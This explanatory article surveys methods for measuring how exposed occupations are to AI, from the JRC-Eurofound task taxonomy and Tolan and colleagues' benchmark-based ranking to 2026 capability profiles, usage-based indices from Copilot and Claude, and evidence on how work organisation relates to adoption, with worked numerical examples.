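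On these averages, neither a lack of cognitive skills nor poor work organisation explains the shortages. But the averages combine very different jobs, as a few of the largest shortage occupations show.

| Occupation | Manual | Cognitive | Digital | Autonomy | Routine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All EU workers | 0.205 | 0.138 | 0.360 | 0.377 | 0.365 |
| Software developers and analysts | 0.039 | 0.254 | 0.923 | 0.535 | 0.238 |
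| Machinery mechanics and repairers | 0.422 | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.337 | 0.335 |
| Personal care workers in health services | 0.330 | 0.061 | 0.133 | 0.319 | 0.462 |
| Nursing and midwifery associate professionals | 0.347 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.250 | 0.464 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.210 | 0.044 | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.407 |

The shortage of software developers, who have a lot of autonomy and little routine, is plausibly due to a lack of qualified people. Shortages of care workers and nurses fit the explanation based on working conditions, because these jobs involve heavy manual work, high routine and little autonomy. When Sostero averages such groups together, their scores for methods largely cancel out.

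The manual index is difficult to interpret because it combines hard physical work, which may put people off, with finger dexterity, which may take years to train. In craft and related trades, 55 per cent of workers were in shortage occupations, the highest share of any major group. This may be because employers lack trained mechanics or because people do not want the work, and the index would be high in either case. Analysing the two questions separately, as the taxonomy does, would help tell these causes apart.

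High routine does not always indicate a bad job either. Three-quarters of nursing and midwifery professionals said their work involved strict procedures to a large or very large extent, and 53 per cent said it was repetitive to the same extent. Some of those procedures protect patients, and nurses may value them. Low autonomy is easier to interpret as a drawback.

Drivers are the best example of why methods matter here. Their manual score is almost exactly average and they do little reading, calculating or computer work, so the content of the job doesn't obviously explain a shortage. But their autonomy score is less than half the average. This might deter applicants, but so might the pay or the hours away from home, which the module's task questions don't cover.

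## How is it used to estimate which tasks AI can do?

The JRC-Eurofound taxonomy lists what people do at work but not what AI can do. Since 2018, economists at the JRC and a group of computer scientists have tried to add this information by linking work tasks to the tests that AI researchers use. The computer scientist who has contributed most regularly is José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València, who studies how to evaluate AI systems and was still developing the approach in 2026.

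### Two meanings of "task"

Fernández-Macías, Gómez and colleagues (2018), in *A multidisciplinary task-based perspective for evaluating the impact of AI autonomy*, explained why work tasks cannot simply be matched with tests of AI. Economists count any productive piece of work as a task, such as calming an angry customer. AI researchers usually mean something much narrower that a computer can mark. For example, MediaEval runs competitions for programs that search and analyse multimedia, and each of its tasks consists of a dataset, a definition of the expected input and output, the correct answers and a scoring formula.

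Fernández-Macías and colleagues call this packaging "encapsulation". It makes progress easy to measure, and they regard it as a major criterion for automation, since a machine can more easily take over a task with clear boundaries. But it also makes the list of benchmarks (standard tests for AI systems) differ from the list of work tasks. No benchmark consists of advising people, for example, and hardly anyone earns a living by naming objects in photographs.

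Researchers have proposed using abilities to link AI systems to work tasks. An ability in this sense is more general than a skill, which is tied to a particular task. Understanding language, for instance, helps a person read letters, advise customers and write reports, and an AI system that understands language could in principle help with all three. Because AI systems now learn from examples, as people do, researchers can ask which abilities a system has acquired.

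The 2018 paper also discusses autonomy and generality. An AI system is autonomous if it can set its own subgoals and change its behaviour, and general if it can do a wide range of tasks. In the taxonomy, by contrast, autonomy means a worker's freedom from direct control. Human labour has always had far more autonomy and generality than machines. Fernández-Macías and colleagues note the paradox that economic growth has relied on an ever finer division of labour, which leaves workers with less of both. When machines took over the narrower work, people tended to move to work that needs more autonomy and generality, until the division of labour reached that work too. They thought AI systems as autonomous and general as people could abruptly change this pattern.

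### From occupations to AI research

*Does AI Qualify for the Job?* (Martínez-Plumed, Tolan and colleagues, 2020) turned the idea of a bridge into a calculation. *Measuring the occupational impact of AI* (Tolan, Pesole and colleagues, 2021) refined the calculation and ranked occupations by their exposure to AI. The JRC had published a working-paper version in 2020. The procedure in the 2021 article has five steps.

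1. Score 119 occupations on 59 work tasks, such as "Read letters, memos or e-mails", on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores come from the European Working Conditions Survey, PIAAC and the American database O*NET. All 59 tasks belong to the content half of an earlier version of the taxonomy.
2. Decide which of 14 cognitive abilities each task needs. The list comes from research on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. It includes comprehension and expression, visual processing, and planning.
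3. Decide in the same way which abilities each of 328 AI benchmarks needs.
4. Weight each benchmark by its share of the documents in AITopics, an archive of AI news and research, that mention it.
5. Add up the research going into each ability, then apply the totals to the occupations that use those abilities.

In the second step, six researchers rated every task, ticking an ability only if no human or robot could do the task without it. They discussed the results and rated the tasks again, and agreement rose from about 81 per cent to 88 per cent. An ability counted as necessary if at least two of the six had ticked it.

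Martínez-Plumed and colleagues write the links between benchmarks and tasks as two matrix products:

a = R · b

t = W · a

The list b contains the weight of each benchmark. R is a table with a row for each ability and a column for each benchmark, showing which abilities each benchmark needs. Multiplying R by b gives a, the amount of AI research going into each ability. W is a similar table with a row for each work task and a column for each ability, and multiplying it by a gives t, the amount of AI research relevant to each task. If a benchmark or task needs several abilities, its weight is split equally between them.

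A small example uses two abilities, two tasks and two invented benchmarks. It takes the links between tasks and abilities from Tolan and colleagues and keeps only those for these two abilities.

| | Comprehension and expression | Social interaction |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: reading test | 1 | 0 |
| Benchmark: conversation test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Task: writing letters | 1 | 0 |
| Task: teaching people | 0.5 | 0.5 |

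Suppose 60 per cent of the documents mention the reading test and 40 per cent the conversation test. The research going into each ability is then:

- Comprehension: 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8
- Social interaction: 0 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

The result for each task is:

- Writing letters: 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.8
- Teaching people: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

Tolan and colleagues go from abilities to occupations slightly differently. They add up how much an occupation's tasks use each ability, counting a task's full score towards every ability it uses, and convert the totals to shares. For example, a clerk might score 0.8 for writing letters, which uses comprehension, and 0.2 for teaching, which uses both comprehension and social interaction. The totals are 1.0 for comprehension (0.8 + 0.2) and 0.2 for social interaction, which gives shares of 0.83 and 0.17. If AI scores 0.8 for comprehension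 and 0.2 for social interaction, the clerk's exposure is 0.83 × 0.8 + 0.17 × 0.2 = 0.70. A teacher who scores 0.4 for letters and 0.8 for teaching has shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and an exposure of 0.56.

They use shares to allow for jobs that combine abilities. In their example, a surgeon may need visual processing as much as someone who sorts offensive pictures online, but must also coordinate it with precise movements, so progress in vision alone should affect the surgeon less. The drawback is that the score doesn't reflect the amount of work. A clerk who did half as much of both tasks would also score 0.70, because the shares would be the same.

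The calculation can also start from a job and identify the AI research that would affect it. For office clerks, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues found that the relevant benchmarks covered extracting data, understanding narratives, answering questions and social interaction. Overall, the research relevant to jobs had a very low correlation with the research actually being done.

### Which abilities and occupations scored high?

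The published scores are based on research activity from 2018, so they show how AI research related to work before large language models came into general use. Most of that research was on visual processing, attention and search, comprehension, conceptualisation and quantitative reasoning. Almost none was on social interaction or metacognition, the ability to judge one's own capabilities.

Occupations were exposed to AI mainly through abilities for dealing with ideas, especially comprehension, attention and search, and conceptualisation. Visual processing contributed very little despite the amount of research on it, because the raters seldom considered it strictly necessary for a task. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues give the example of reading a manual, which a blind person can do in Braille.

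The table shows where some of the 119 occupations ranked, with 1 being the most exposed. The last two columns show what the rank would have been if the raters had been one standard deviation stricter or more generous in linking abilities to tasks.

| Occupation | Rank | Stricter links | More generous links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrotechnology engineers | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Software developers and analysts | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
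| Mixed crop and animal farmers | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Numerical clerks | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Train drivers and related workers | 0.72 | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| Medical doctors | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Assemblers | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| Nursing and midwifery professionals | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Heavy truck and bus drivers | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Shop salespersons | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Cashiers and ticket clerks | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
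| Cleaners and helpers | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.08 |

Tolan and colleagues found that engineers and doctors were among the jobs more exposed to AI, that assemblers and cashiers were among the less exposed, and that exposure generally rose with pay. This is nearly the opposite of the ranking we would expect if machines took routine jobs first. Under both approaches, exposure is high for numerical clerks, whose bookkeeping Autor and colleagues had classed as routine in 2003.

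Tolan and colleagues stress that exposure is not the same as automation and think AI is more likely to assist highly exposed workers than replace them. They therefore did not expect AI to hollow out the middle of the labour market. Because the exposed workers are mostly well paid, AI could reduce income inequality if it replaced them and increase it if it made them more productive.

### How good were the 2021 estimates?

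The method measures how much people write about a benchmark, not how well AI systems perform on it. Tolan and colleagues chose this measure of activity because performance scores are hard to compare. Video game and translation scores, for example, have no common scale. But Tolan and colleagues note that researchers pay less attention to problems that are already solved or still too hard. A low activity score can therefore mean that AI is very good at something or very bad at it.

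The way they counted activity causes another problem, because searches for names such as Go, DRIVE and RACE most likely also found the everyday words. The board game Go accounts for 17 per cent of the documents, six times as much as ImageNet, the photograph collection behind many advances in image recognition. DRIVE, a small set of eye scans, has 5 per cent, and RACE, a reading test, has almost 2 per cent. Go's share was, if anything, slightly higher in 2008 than in 2018, although AI's landmark win against a world-class player came only in 2016.

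As a check, Tolan and colleagues compared the document counts with Google searches for the same benchmarks and found a moderate correlation of 0.43. The correlation rose to 0.68 when they left out benchmarks that hardly anyone searched for, which were more than 80 per cent of the total. This comparison cannot rule out the naming problem, because people also type "go", "drive" and "race" into Google for other reasons.

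The benchmarks are dated. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has over 6 per cent of the weight. Most of the tests come from a time when researchers built a separate system for each one, so a program that won at Go could not read text. A single language model can attempt many kinds of task, and the number of documents about each old test is a poor guide to what it can do. Researchers could replace the benchmarks and keep the method, as Tolan and colleagues intended, but the 2021 ranking still reflects the old ones.

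The ratings were also subjective. Only two of the six raters had to tick an ability to link it to a task. The final ratings link negotiation to quantitative reasoning, for instance, although only two raters thought negotiation required it. The last two columns of the table above show how such decisions affect the ranks. The ranks at both ends are fairly stable, as is that of doctors, but many in between change. Train drivers rank far above truck drivers on the published score, but slightly below them if the raters link abilities more generously.

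The high rank of mixed farmers, above doctors, is also hard to believe. This may partly be because the scores use shares, so a job with little intellectual work can still score high if it makes few other demands. Truck drivers may rank too low because the 59 tasks leave out navigation, which the revised taxonomy added later. Tolan and colleagues expected the omission to make little difference, partly because there was little AI research on navigation, but they also say it may be one reason another measure rates drivers much higher.

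The calculation's most important omission is the half of the taxonomy that describes how work is done. It converts only task content into abilities, so it leaves out autonomy, teamwork and routine. The nurse on the protocol ward would get nearly the same score as before the protocol. Yet the 2018 paper argued that reorganising a task can be a precondition for automating it, and a written protocol is a step towards encapsulation. The method therefore ignores one of the best clues to whether an employer could hand the task over to AI. Tolan and colleagues suggest adding work organisation in future research.

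### Testing what AI systems can do

In August 2026, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, including Hernández-Orallo, kept the idea of abilities but changed most of the rest of the method. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, they tested AI systems directly and asked workers which abilities their work needs. The consultancy Accenture supported the research. Unlike measures based on people's forecasts of what AI can do or on how they already use it, this approach lets researchers update the description of AI without changing the description of the work.

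Prunty and colleagues began with 18 capabilities and wrote a scale for each, from 0 (a test question does not need it) to 5 (a very high level). Two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash, used these scales to rate the demands of questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The researchers dropped two capabilities, attention and prospective memory, on which the models' ratings did not agree. They then merged capabilities that the same questions tended to need, which left eight. The final set had 19,535 questions.

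They compared how demanding each question was with whether a system answered it correctly, much as one might work out how high an athlete can jump from the heights of the bars they cleared. For each capability k, the margin is the system's capability minus the demand of the question:

m_k = c_k − D_k

The chance of a correct answer depends on all the margins together, and the lowest counts most:

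z = α − ln(average of e^(−m_k))

A standard S-shaped curve converts z into a probability, with z = 0 giving 50 per cent. The constant α is the same for every system. Suppose a question needs language at level 2 and planning at level 3. A system with the average scores of the six systems in the study, 4.02 for language and 1.99 for planning, has margins of 2.02 and −1.01. With α set to 0 for simplicity, z is −0.36 and the chance of success is 41 per cent. If strong language ability could fully make up for weak planning, the formula would use the plain average of the margins and the chance would be 62 per cent.

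The six systems were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o mini, GPT-5 nano and o4-mini from OpenAI. The table shows their average results.

| Capability | Average capability | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Information integration and control | 3.70 | 58.8% |
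| Episodic memory (events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Action planning and simulation | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning (how actions and objects bring about results) | 1.22 | 56.8% |
| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

The systems had similar strengths and weaknesses but differed in overall level. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the strongest, largely because it scored much higher on planning, with 4.25 against 2.37 for the next-best system.

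Social cognition is among the systems' best capabilities, although Tolan and colleagues thought in 2021 that AI was unlikely to affect abilities for dealing with people in the near future. The comparison is inexact, because answering written questions about feelings is easier than handling an upset customer, but it suggests that research activity was a poor guide to what AI would soon be able to do.

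The percentages of correct answers are almost the same for language and planning, but the estimated capabilities are far apart because they depend heavily on the demand ratings and the formula. To check the formula, the researchers simulated 20 systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the systems' answers. They recovered the pattern of strengths and weaknesses well (a correlation of 0.92). However, they used the same formula to produce the answers and to analyse them, so the check does not show that real systems follow it.

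### What workers said they needed

Prunty and colleagues described the work using 410 questionnaires, 85 from employees of partner companies and 325 from people recruited online. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18 that included researching, checking and managing people. For each activity, they picked the five capabilities that mattered most and divided 100 points between them.

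The suitability of a system for an activity is a weighted average of its capabilities, with the workers' points as the weights w:

ln S = Σ w_k · c_k

If workers gave language a weight of 0.6 and planning 0.4, a system with the average capabilities above would score 0.6 × 4.02 + 0.4 × 1.99 = 3.21.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second. The models' order hardly changed between activities because workers in very different jobs gave most of their points to the same capabilities: planning, language, and memory for facts, procedures and the information in hand. Social activities, such as building rapport, were a partial exception. After accounting for how important each activity was to the workers, the researchers ranked researching, administration and analysing data as the best candidates for AI.

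The similar order means that the method is better at comparing systems than at comparing tasks, which is a serious limit for anyone who wants to know which tasks AI can do. This is partly because workers rate how important a capability is on the questionnaire, not how much of it the work requires. They might give the same weights to a two-line email and a difficult contract, and a system would then get the same score for both. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the scores as a way to choose candidates for a trial, not as a prediction of success. They suggest rating the demands of real work tasks on the scales they used for the test questions.

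### What the new method repairs

| | 2021 method | 2026 method |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence about AI | Documents about 328 benchmarks | Six systems' answers to 19,535 questions |
| Links between tests and abilities | Yes or no, from AI researchers | Levels 0 to 5, from two language models using written scales |
| Description of work | 59 tasks in 119 occupations | 18 activities in six broad fields of work |
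| Links between work and abilities | Ratings by six researchers | Points from 410 workers |
| Autonomy, teamwork and routine | Absent | Absent |

The new method's biggest improvement is that it measures performance. Its graded demands, unlike yes-or-no links, also let researchers tell whether a system fails because a question is hard or because it lacks a capability. Workers now judge what their own work needs, though they may overlook abilities they use without thinking. Prunty and colleagues suspect that this is why workers rarely chose spatial reasoning or object permanence.

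The question ratings are still somewhat subjective. The two language models' ratings were strongly correlated for reasoning about other people's minds (0.81) but only weakly for mental simulation (0.38). Gemini 3 Flash was both a rater and one of the six systems tested. Prunty and colleagues answer the charge of circularity by arguing that the models only applied scales that people had written. This is a reasonable defence, but a rater from outside the six would have been better.

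The benchmarks are newer than those of 2021, but they consist almost entirely of text, none of their questions reaches the highest level of demand, and few test long plans or the use of tools. The study also tested the models alone, but many employers now use agents, which combine a model with tools and external memory. An agent that keeps a log of a warehouse's stock can make up for a model's poor object permanence. The low scores for planning and objects may therefore understate what AI could do at work in 2026, especially as developers have since released stronger models.

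The new method also no longer uses the taxonomy. Its 18 activities, adapted from O*NET, are much broader than the taxonomy's 59 tasks, so nearly all manual work falls under "tool use". It has no scores for occupations, and only 70 of the 410 respondents worked in warehouses, manufacturing, maintenance or repair. Combining the 2026 tests with the taxonomy's detailed tasks would recover much of this information, but researchers would first have to work out how much of each capability those tasks require.

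## How does it compare with other measures of exposure to AI?

Economists have measured jobs' exposure to AI in many ways besides Tolan and colleagues' ranking of 119 occupations. They have experts, workers or language models score whole occupations, single tasks or conversations with a chatbot. Nearly all of these measures leave out how employers organise the work, which is a large part of the JRC-Eurofound taxonomy.

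### Why two early estimates differed so much

Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne published the most famous early estimate in 2013. They used experts' judgements to score how easily computers could do 702 US occupations, and concluded that 47 per cent of US jobs were at high risk. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the share at about 9 per cent. They looked at the tasks within each occupation instead of the occupation as a whole, according to *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), which gives their estimate as 9 to 14 per cent across OECD countries.

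Rating whole occupations can put far more workers at high risk than looking at what each worker does. Experts who consider bookkeeping as a whole may decide that software can do nearly all of it, which puts every bookkeeper at high risk. In a hypothetical survey of 100 bookkeepers, twenty say they only record and reconcile payments, and software could do 90 per cent of their tasks. The other eighty also chase late payers, explain the accounts to the owner and train new staff, so software could do 60 per cent of theirs. If "high risk" means that software could do more than 70 per cent of a job, only the first twenty are at high risk.

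The lower estimate can also mislead. Software could do 66 per cent of these bookkeepers' tasks on average, so the eighty who fall below the cut-off could still lose most of their work.

Arntz and colleagues' correction addresses Bisello and colleagues' criticism of classifying whole occupations. The 2021 JRC-Eurofound database addresses it only partly, because it still gives all bookkeepers in the same sector one score.

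The tasks that software cannot do may also protect workers less than they did in 2016. Gupta and Kumar argue that earlier measures assume machines take over tasks one at a time while people keep coordinating them. They focus on agentic AI, meaning systems that receive a goal, choose their tools, track their progress and deliver finished work without a person stepping in. If, hypothetically, such systems could close the monthly accounts at 80 per cent of a bookkeeper's quality, and one person could catch the errors of fifty systems, an employer might abolish the job and keep a small team for exceptions, even though some of the bookkeeper's tasks would remain.

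### Could a language model halve the time?

Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI, asked a narrower question in *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). They counted a task as exposed if a worker with access to a language model could do it in half the time or less without loss of quality. They took the tasks from the American database O*NET, and both people and GPT-4 rated them.

An AI model can do some tasks directly but needs extra software for others. Eloundou and colleagues therefore calculated three scores. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) explains the one most researchers use, β (beta), which gives full weight to tasks that a model can do directly and half weight to those that need extra software. If an occupation has 20 equally important tasks, of which 5 need only the model and 8 need extra software, β is (5 + 0.5 × 8) / 20 = 0.45. Counting only the first group would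 give 0.25, and counting both in full would give 0.65.

*AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes these scores as a central input to the debate on the future of work. The main result was that 80 per cent of US workers had at least 10 per cent of their tasks exposed, and 19 per cent had at least half. These figures are not comparable with Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent, because a task counts as exposed if AI speeds it up, even if a person still does it.

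In 2021, Felten, Raj and Seamans used a method closer to that of Tolan and colleagues, linking ten AI applications, such as translation and reading comprehension, to the abilities that each occupation requires. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* reports a correlation of 0.85 between their index and β across 889 occupations. The broad ranking of occupations therefore does not depend much on the method, perhaps because any sensible method will separate desk work from manual work.

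The level of the scores is much less stable. Lund and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues repeated the exercise with three newer models, using the same instructions, and that average exposure diverged by a factor of 3.6. The models disagreed most about supervisors and about occupations that combine thinking with physical work, such as nursing, so the choice of model can also affect how occupations rank. Supervision was also hard to place in the taxonomy, because managing doesn't fit neatly under either content or method.

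### Measuring what people use AI for

Researchers at AI companies can look at what people ask AI to do, rather than what it could do. In *Working with AI* (2025), Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft analysed 200,000 anonymised American conversations with Bing Copilot, a free chatbot, from January to September 2024. They used GPT-4o to mark which of 332 work activities from O*NET matched each conversation.

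They classified the user's goal and the AI's action separately. If someone asks how to clear a paper jam, the goal is to repair equipment and the action is to explain how. In the taxonomy's terms, the user's task is physical and the chatbot's is closer to teaching. In 40 per cent of conversations the two sets of activities did not overlap at all, so a worker's use of AI does not necessarily mean that AI is doing the worker's task.

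From this they calculated a score for how applicable AI is to each occupation:

a = Σ w · c · s

The sum covers only activities that make up at least 0.05 per cent of Copilot use. The weight w is how important an activity is to the occupation, c is the share of conversations in which Copilot completed the task, and s is the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity. Suppose an editor's job consists of correcting texts (w = 0.5), writing to authors (0.3) and checking printed proofs at the press (0.2). With c = 0.9 and s = 0.6, correcting adds 0.27. With c = 0.8 and s = 0.5, writing adds 0.12. Hardly anyone asks Copilot about checking proofs at a press, so that activity falls below the threshold and adds nothing. The score is 0.39. Tomlinson and colleagues make this calculation once for users' goals and once for the AI's actions, and average the two results.

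The scores based on Copilot data correlate at 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues but only at 0.13 with wages. Tolan and colleagues' scores generally rose with pay, and shop salespersons were near the bottom. In the Copilot data, sales is among the highest-scoring groups, along with computing and office support. Explaining products mostly means passing on information, which chatbots turned out to be good at.

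The classification is approximate. Agreement between GPT-4o and human raters was 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, compared with 0.51 between two people. The sample also includes people who used a consumer chatbot for any purpose, so it does not show what happens at work.

Like the Microsoft study, the Anthropic Economic Index classifies conversations with an AI model, in this case Anthropic's Claude. It matches each conversation to tasks that belong to particular occupations, whereas the Microsoft study uses activities that many occupations share. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* analyses a release covering four million conversations, in which 5 per cent of tasks accounted for 59 per cent of use.

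Some researchers combine actual use of AI with theoretical exposure in a single score. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), one measure gives a task a score of 0 if it accounts for fewer than 100 queries, or 0.0025 per cent of Claude traffic, or if its β is below 0.5. This avoids counting tasks that AI could do in theory but is rarely used for. However, *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), which compares exposure scores with working conditions, warns that a hybrid score is not independent evidence of adoption because it is partly based on theoretical exposure.

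### Doing the work or judging it

In *Execution and Evaluation*, Gan (2026) asks what work is left for people once a machine can produce a first draft. Execution means producing something, such as writing code or entering data. Evaluation means judging whether the result is correct and fit for use. Gan had a language model score all 19,265 task statements in O*NET on a scale from evaluation to execution, and separately score whether AI could do each task.

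Four people then rated a random sample of 200 statements without seeing the model's scores. The average pair of raters differed by nearly 24 points on a 100-point scale. But the model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four, and predicted the ratings of any three raters better than the fourth rater did. The scores are therefore a fair guide to how people would rate a group of tasks, though the score for any single task is debatable.

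The theory behind the measure is that some judging must stay with people, because somebody has to take responsibility. Gan expresses the human labour needed for a fixed amount of output as:

H = e · s + (1 − e) · r

Here e is the share of execution in a role, s is the human labour that each unit of execution still needs, and r is the share of evaluation that people must do regardless of what AI can do. If s is 1 and r is 0.5, a role with e = 0.6 needs 0.8 units of labour, and one with e = 0.4 needs 0.7. If AI then reduces s by a tenth, the first role loses 0.06 units, or 7.5 per cent, and the second loses 0.04 units, or 5.7 per cent. The result depends on people keeping some of the evaluation, an assumption that Gan does not test.

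Gan distinguishes execution from routine. Complex surgery is execution without routine, and checking a document against a fixed standard is routine evaluation. Among white-collar occupations, the two scores correlate at only 0.43. The taxonomy has no matching distinction. Judging information falls partly under problem solving, and checking colleagues' work falls partly under managing. This gap may be smaller than it seems, because O*NET's existing ratings for activities such as inspecting and monitoring predicted employment growth from 2019 to 2025 much better than the new score did.

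The table sets these measures beside each other.

| Measure | What it scores | Who or what scores it | Are work methods included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 702 whole occupations | Experts | No |
| Arntz and colleagues | Tasks of individual workers | Workers' survey answers and a statistical model | Not separately |
| Eloundou and colleagues | O*NET tasks | People and GPT-4 | No |
| Tolan and colleagues | 59 tasks in 119 occupations | Researchers, using AI benchmarks | No |
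| Tomlinson and colleagues | 332 work activities | Copilot use, classified by GPT-4o | No |
| Anthropic Economic Index | O*NET tasks | Claude use, classified by a language model | No |
| Gan | 19,265 O*NET task statements | A language model, checked against four people | No, but compared with a routine index |

### What would work methods add?

Suppose two insurance clerks decide what to pay on the same kind of claim. One follows a written checklist in a system that stores every claim and its outcome. The other works from paper files and long experience. Eloundou and colleagues' method would give both the same score because their tasks are the same. But the first clerk's employer already has instructions to give an AI system and past claims with recorded outcomes to test it on.

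Standardisation may also make little difference now, or even have the opposite effect. Ordinary software may already have taken over the most standardised claims, and language models need less explicit instruction than older programs did. Gan found that AI's ability to do the tasks of white-collar occupations was essentially unrelated to how routine those occupations were (−0.07). So if methods matter, it is probably because they affect how easily an employer can use AI rather than what AI can do.

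The best European evidence on how exposure relates to use comes from Henseke's *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses the 2024 European Working Conditions Survey. Eurofound interviewed about 36,600 workers in 35 countries for the survey, and 12 per cent said they used AI such as ChatGPT at work. Henseke measured exposure with an index that applies Eloundou and colleagues' question to the tasks in PIAAC, the OECD's skills survey. The share of workers using AI rose from 1.5 per cent in the least exposed fifth of occupations to nearly a quarter in the most exposed fifth.

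Henseke then compared employees within the same broad occupation to find which features of a job make exposed workers more likely to use AI. The table shows how much each feature strengthens the link between exposure and use. A figure of 1.9 means that exposure raises the chance of using AI by 1.9 percentage points more for a worker who scores one standard deviation higher on the feature.

| Feature of the job | Tested separately | Tested with the other features |
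|---|---|---|
| Abstract tasks, such as solving problems | +3.1 | +1.9 |
| Say in the organisation's decisions | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| Freedom over the order, methods and speed of work | +1.7 | +0.4 (not significant) |
| Routine | −0.7 (not significant) | −0.5 (not significant) |

Routine made no detectable difference. Freedom over one's own tasks ("latitude" in the taxonomy) made a difference only when Henseke did not account for the features that tend to accompany it. Influence over wider decisions did make a difference. It is also a feature of how employers organise work, but the taxonomy does not include it.

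These results do not settle the case of the two clerks. Henseke's routine index covers monotonous and repetitive work but leaves out standardisation, the component most likely to help an employer. More importantly, the survey records workers using AI, and in early 2024 many of them had probably chosen to try it themselves, which is easier for people with a say at work. An employer who wants to hand a whole process over to AI may instead look for jobs where workers have little say and the system records every step.

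There is slightly better evidence that digital records make work easier to hand over to AI. Exposure predicted AI use far more strongly in countries where more people work at a computer nearly all the time (a correlation of 0.88 across the 35 countries). In Romania, even workers in highly exposed occupations rarely used AI. But people have to use a computer to use a chatbot at all, so this evidence is still weak.

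*What Work is AI Actually Doing?* relates Claude use to how routine a task is. The paper used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to score tasks on 35 traits, and found that people used Claude slightly less for tasks with predictable outcomes (a correlation of −0.135) and frequent repetition (−0.131). Each correlation accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in use. The analysis also covers only 3,514 tasks, all with some recorded use, so it cannot explain why people never bring most tasks to Claude. The routine score is flawed because one of its five parts is a task's susceptibility to automation. A company that automates routine work would also normally connect a model directly to its own systems, and chatbot conversations do not capture that use.

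Gupta and Kumar come closest to including the organisation of work in an exposure score. They multiply AI's ability to do each task by a "workflow coverage" factor, which is lower if the task needs personal rapport, legal responsibility, physical presence or the handling of exceptions. But they derive the factor from keywords in O*NET's descriptions, so negotiating prices loses a quarter of its coverage while consulting clients to resolve problems loses nothing. The method also cannot distinguish the two insurance clerks, because they share one description.

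No published study appears to have tested whether standardisation or close control predicts which tasks employers give to AI, or which jobs they cut as a result. Henseke's approach could partly answer this question. If the 2024 survey kept the 2015 questions that Bisello and colleagues used to measure standardisation, a researcher could add standardisation to the table above. The researcher would still need another source for what employers had introduced, as distinct from what workers used.

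AI may also change the methods of work. Henseke cites Holm and Lorenz (2022), a Danish study from before generative AI, which found that workers had less autonomy and tighter limits on their pace where AI gave them instructions instead of information. An exposure score that covers only content would miss this even if it perfectly predicted which tasks AI takes over.

### Two statements from 2017

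In their 2017 draft, Fernández-Macías and Bisello wrote that even the most advanced machines could not replace people in human interaction, and that social work would therefore probably keep growing. The claim about machines no longer holds in general. Gupta and Kumar report that by mid-2024 AI agents were resolving customer service requests without passing them to a person. Tomlinson and colleagues found that Copilot mostly communicated, taught and explained, and that these were among the activities it did best.

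The Copilot result is weaker evidence than it seems, since almost any chatbot reply is communication. It also does not show that a person would otherwise have given the explanation. In the Claude data, the social skill a task needs had almost no relation to how much people used AI for it. *What Work is AI Actually Doing?* takes this as a sign that social skills remain a human advantage. But if that advantage kept people from using AI, they would use it less for tasks that need more social skill, and they do not.

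Exposure to AI depends on the kind of social task. Machines can do at least part of the work of serving customers by chat and teaching facts. Caring often involves washing or lifting someone, which a language model cannot do, and a patient may also want a person there. The taxonomy's separate entries for serving, teaching, selling, managing and caring are therefore more useful for judging exposure than its total for social tasks.

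The other statement was that machines have no real agency and so always need people behind them, at least until a proper artificial intelligence exists. The taxonomy treats robots as tools on this basis. Whether the statement still holds depends on what agency means. If agency means choosing the steps towards a goal, agentic systems now have it, and calling them sophisticated tools hides an important difference between them and a welding robot.

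By agency, Fernández-Macías and Bisello also meant that an employer has to win workers' cooperation. An AI system does not ask for higher pay or slow down in protest, so it still differs from workers in this sense. If Braverman was right that managers want control, this difference may even be a reason to buy the system.

People still design, instruct and check AI systems. The 2017 draft goes further and concludes from this that even advanced robots mainly make the remaining workers more productive. But the need for some human labour is little evidence of how much will be needed. If one person checks fifty bookkeeping agents, that person is very productive, but most of the other bookkeepers have lost their jobs.

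### Do the scores predict changes in employment?

Exposure scores are fairly good at predicting who uses AI. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found that 51.8 per cent of workers in South Korea used generative AI for work. Use was higher in more exposed occupations, as Henseke found in Europe. Researchers disagree about whether the scores also predict who loses work.

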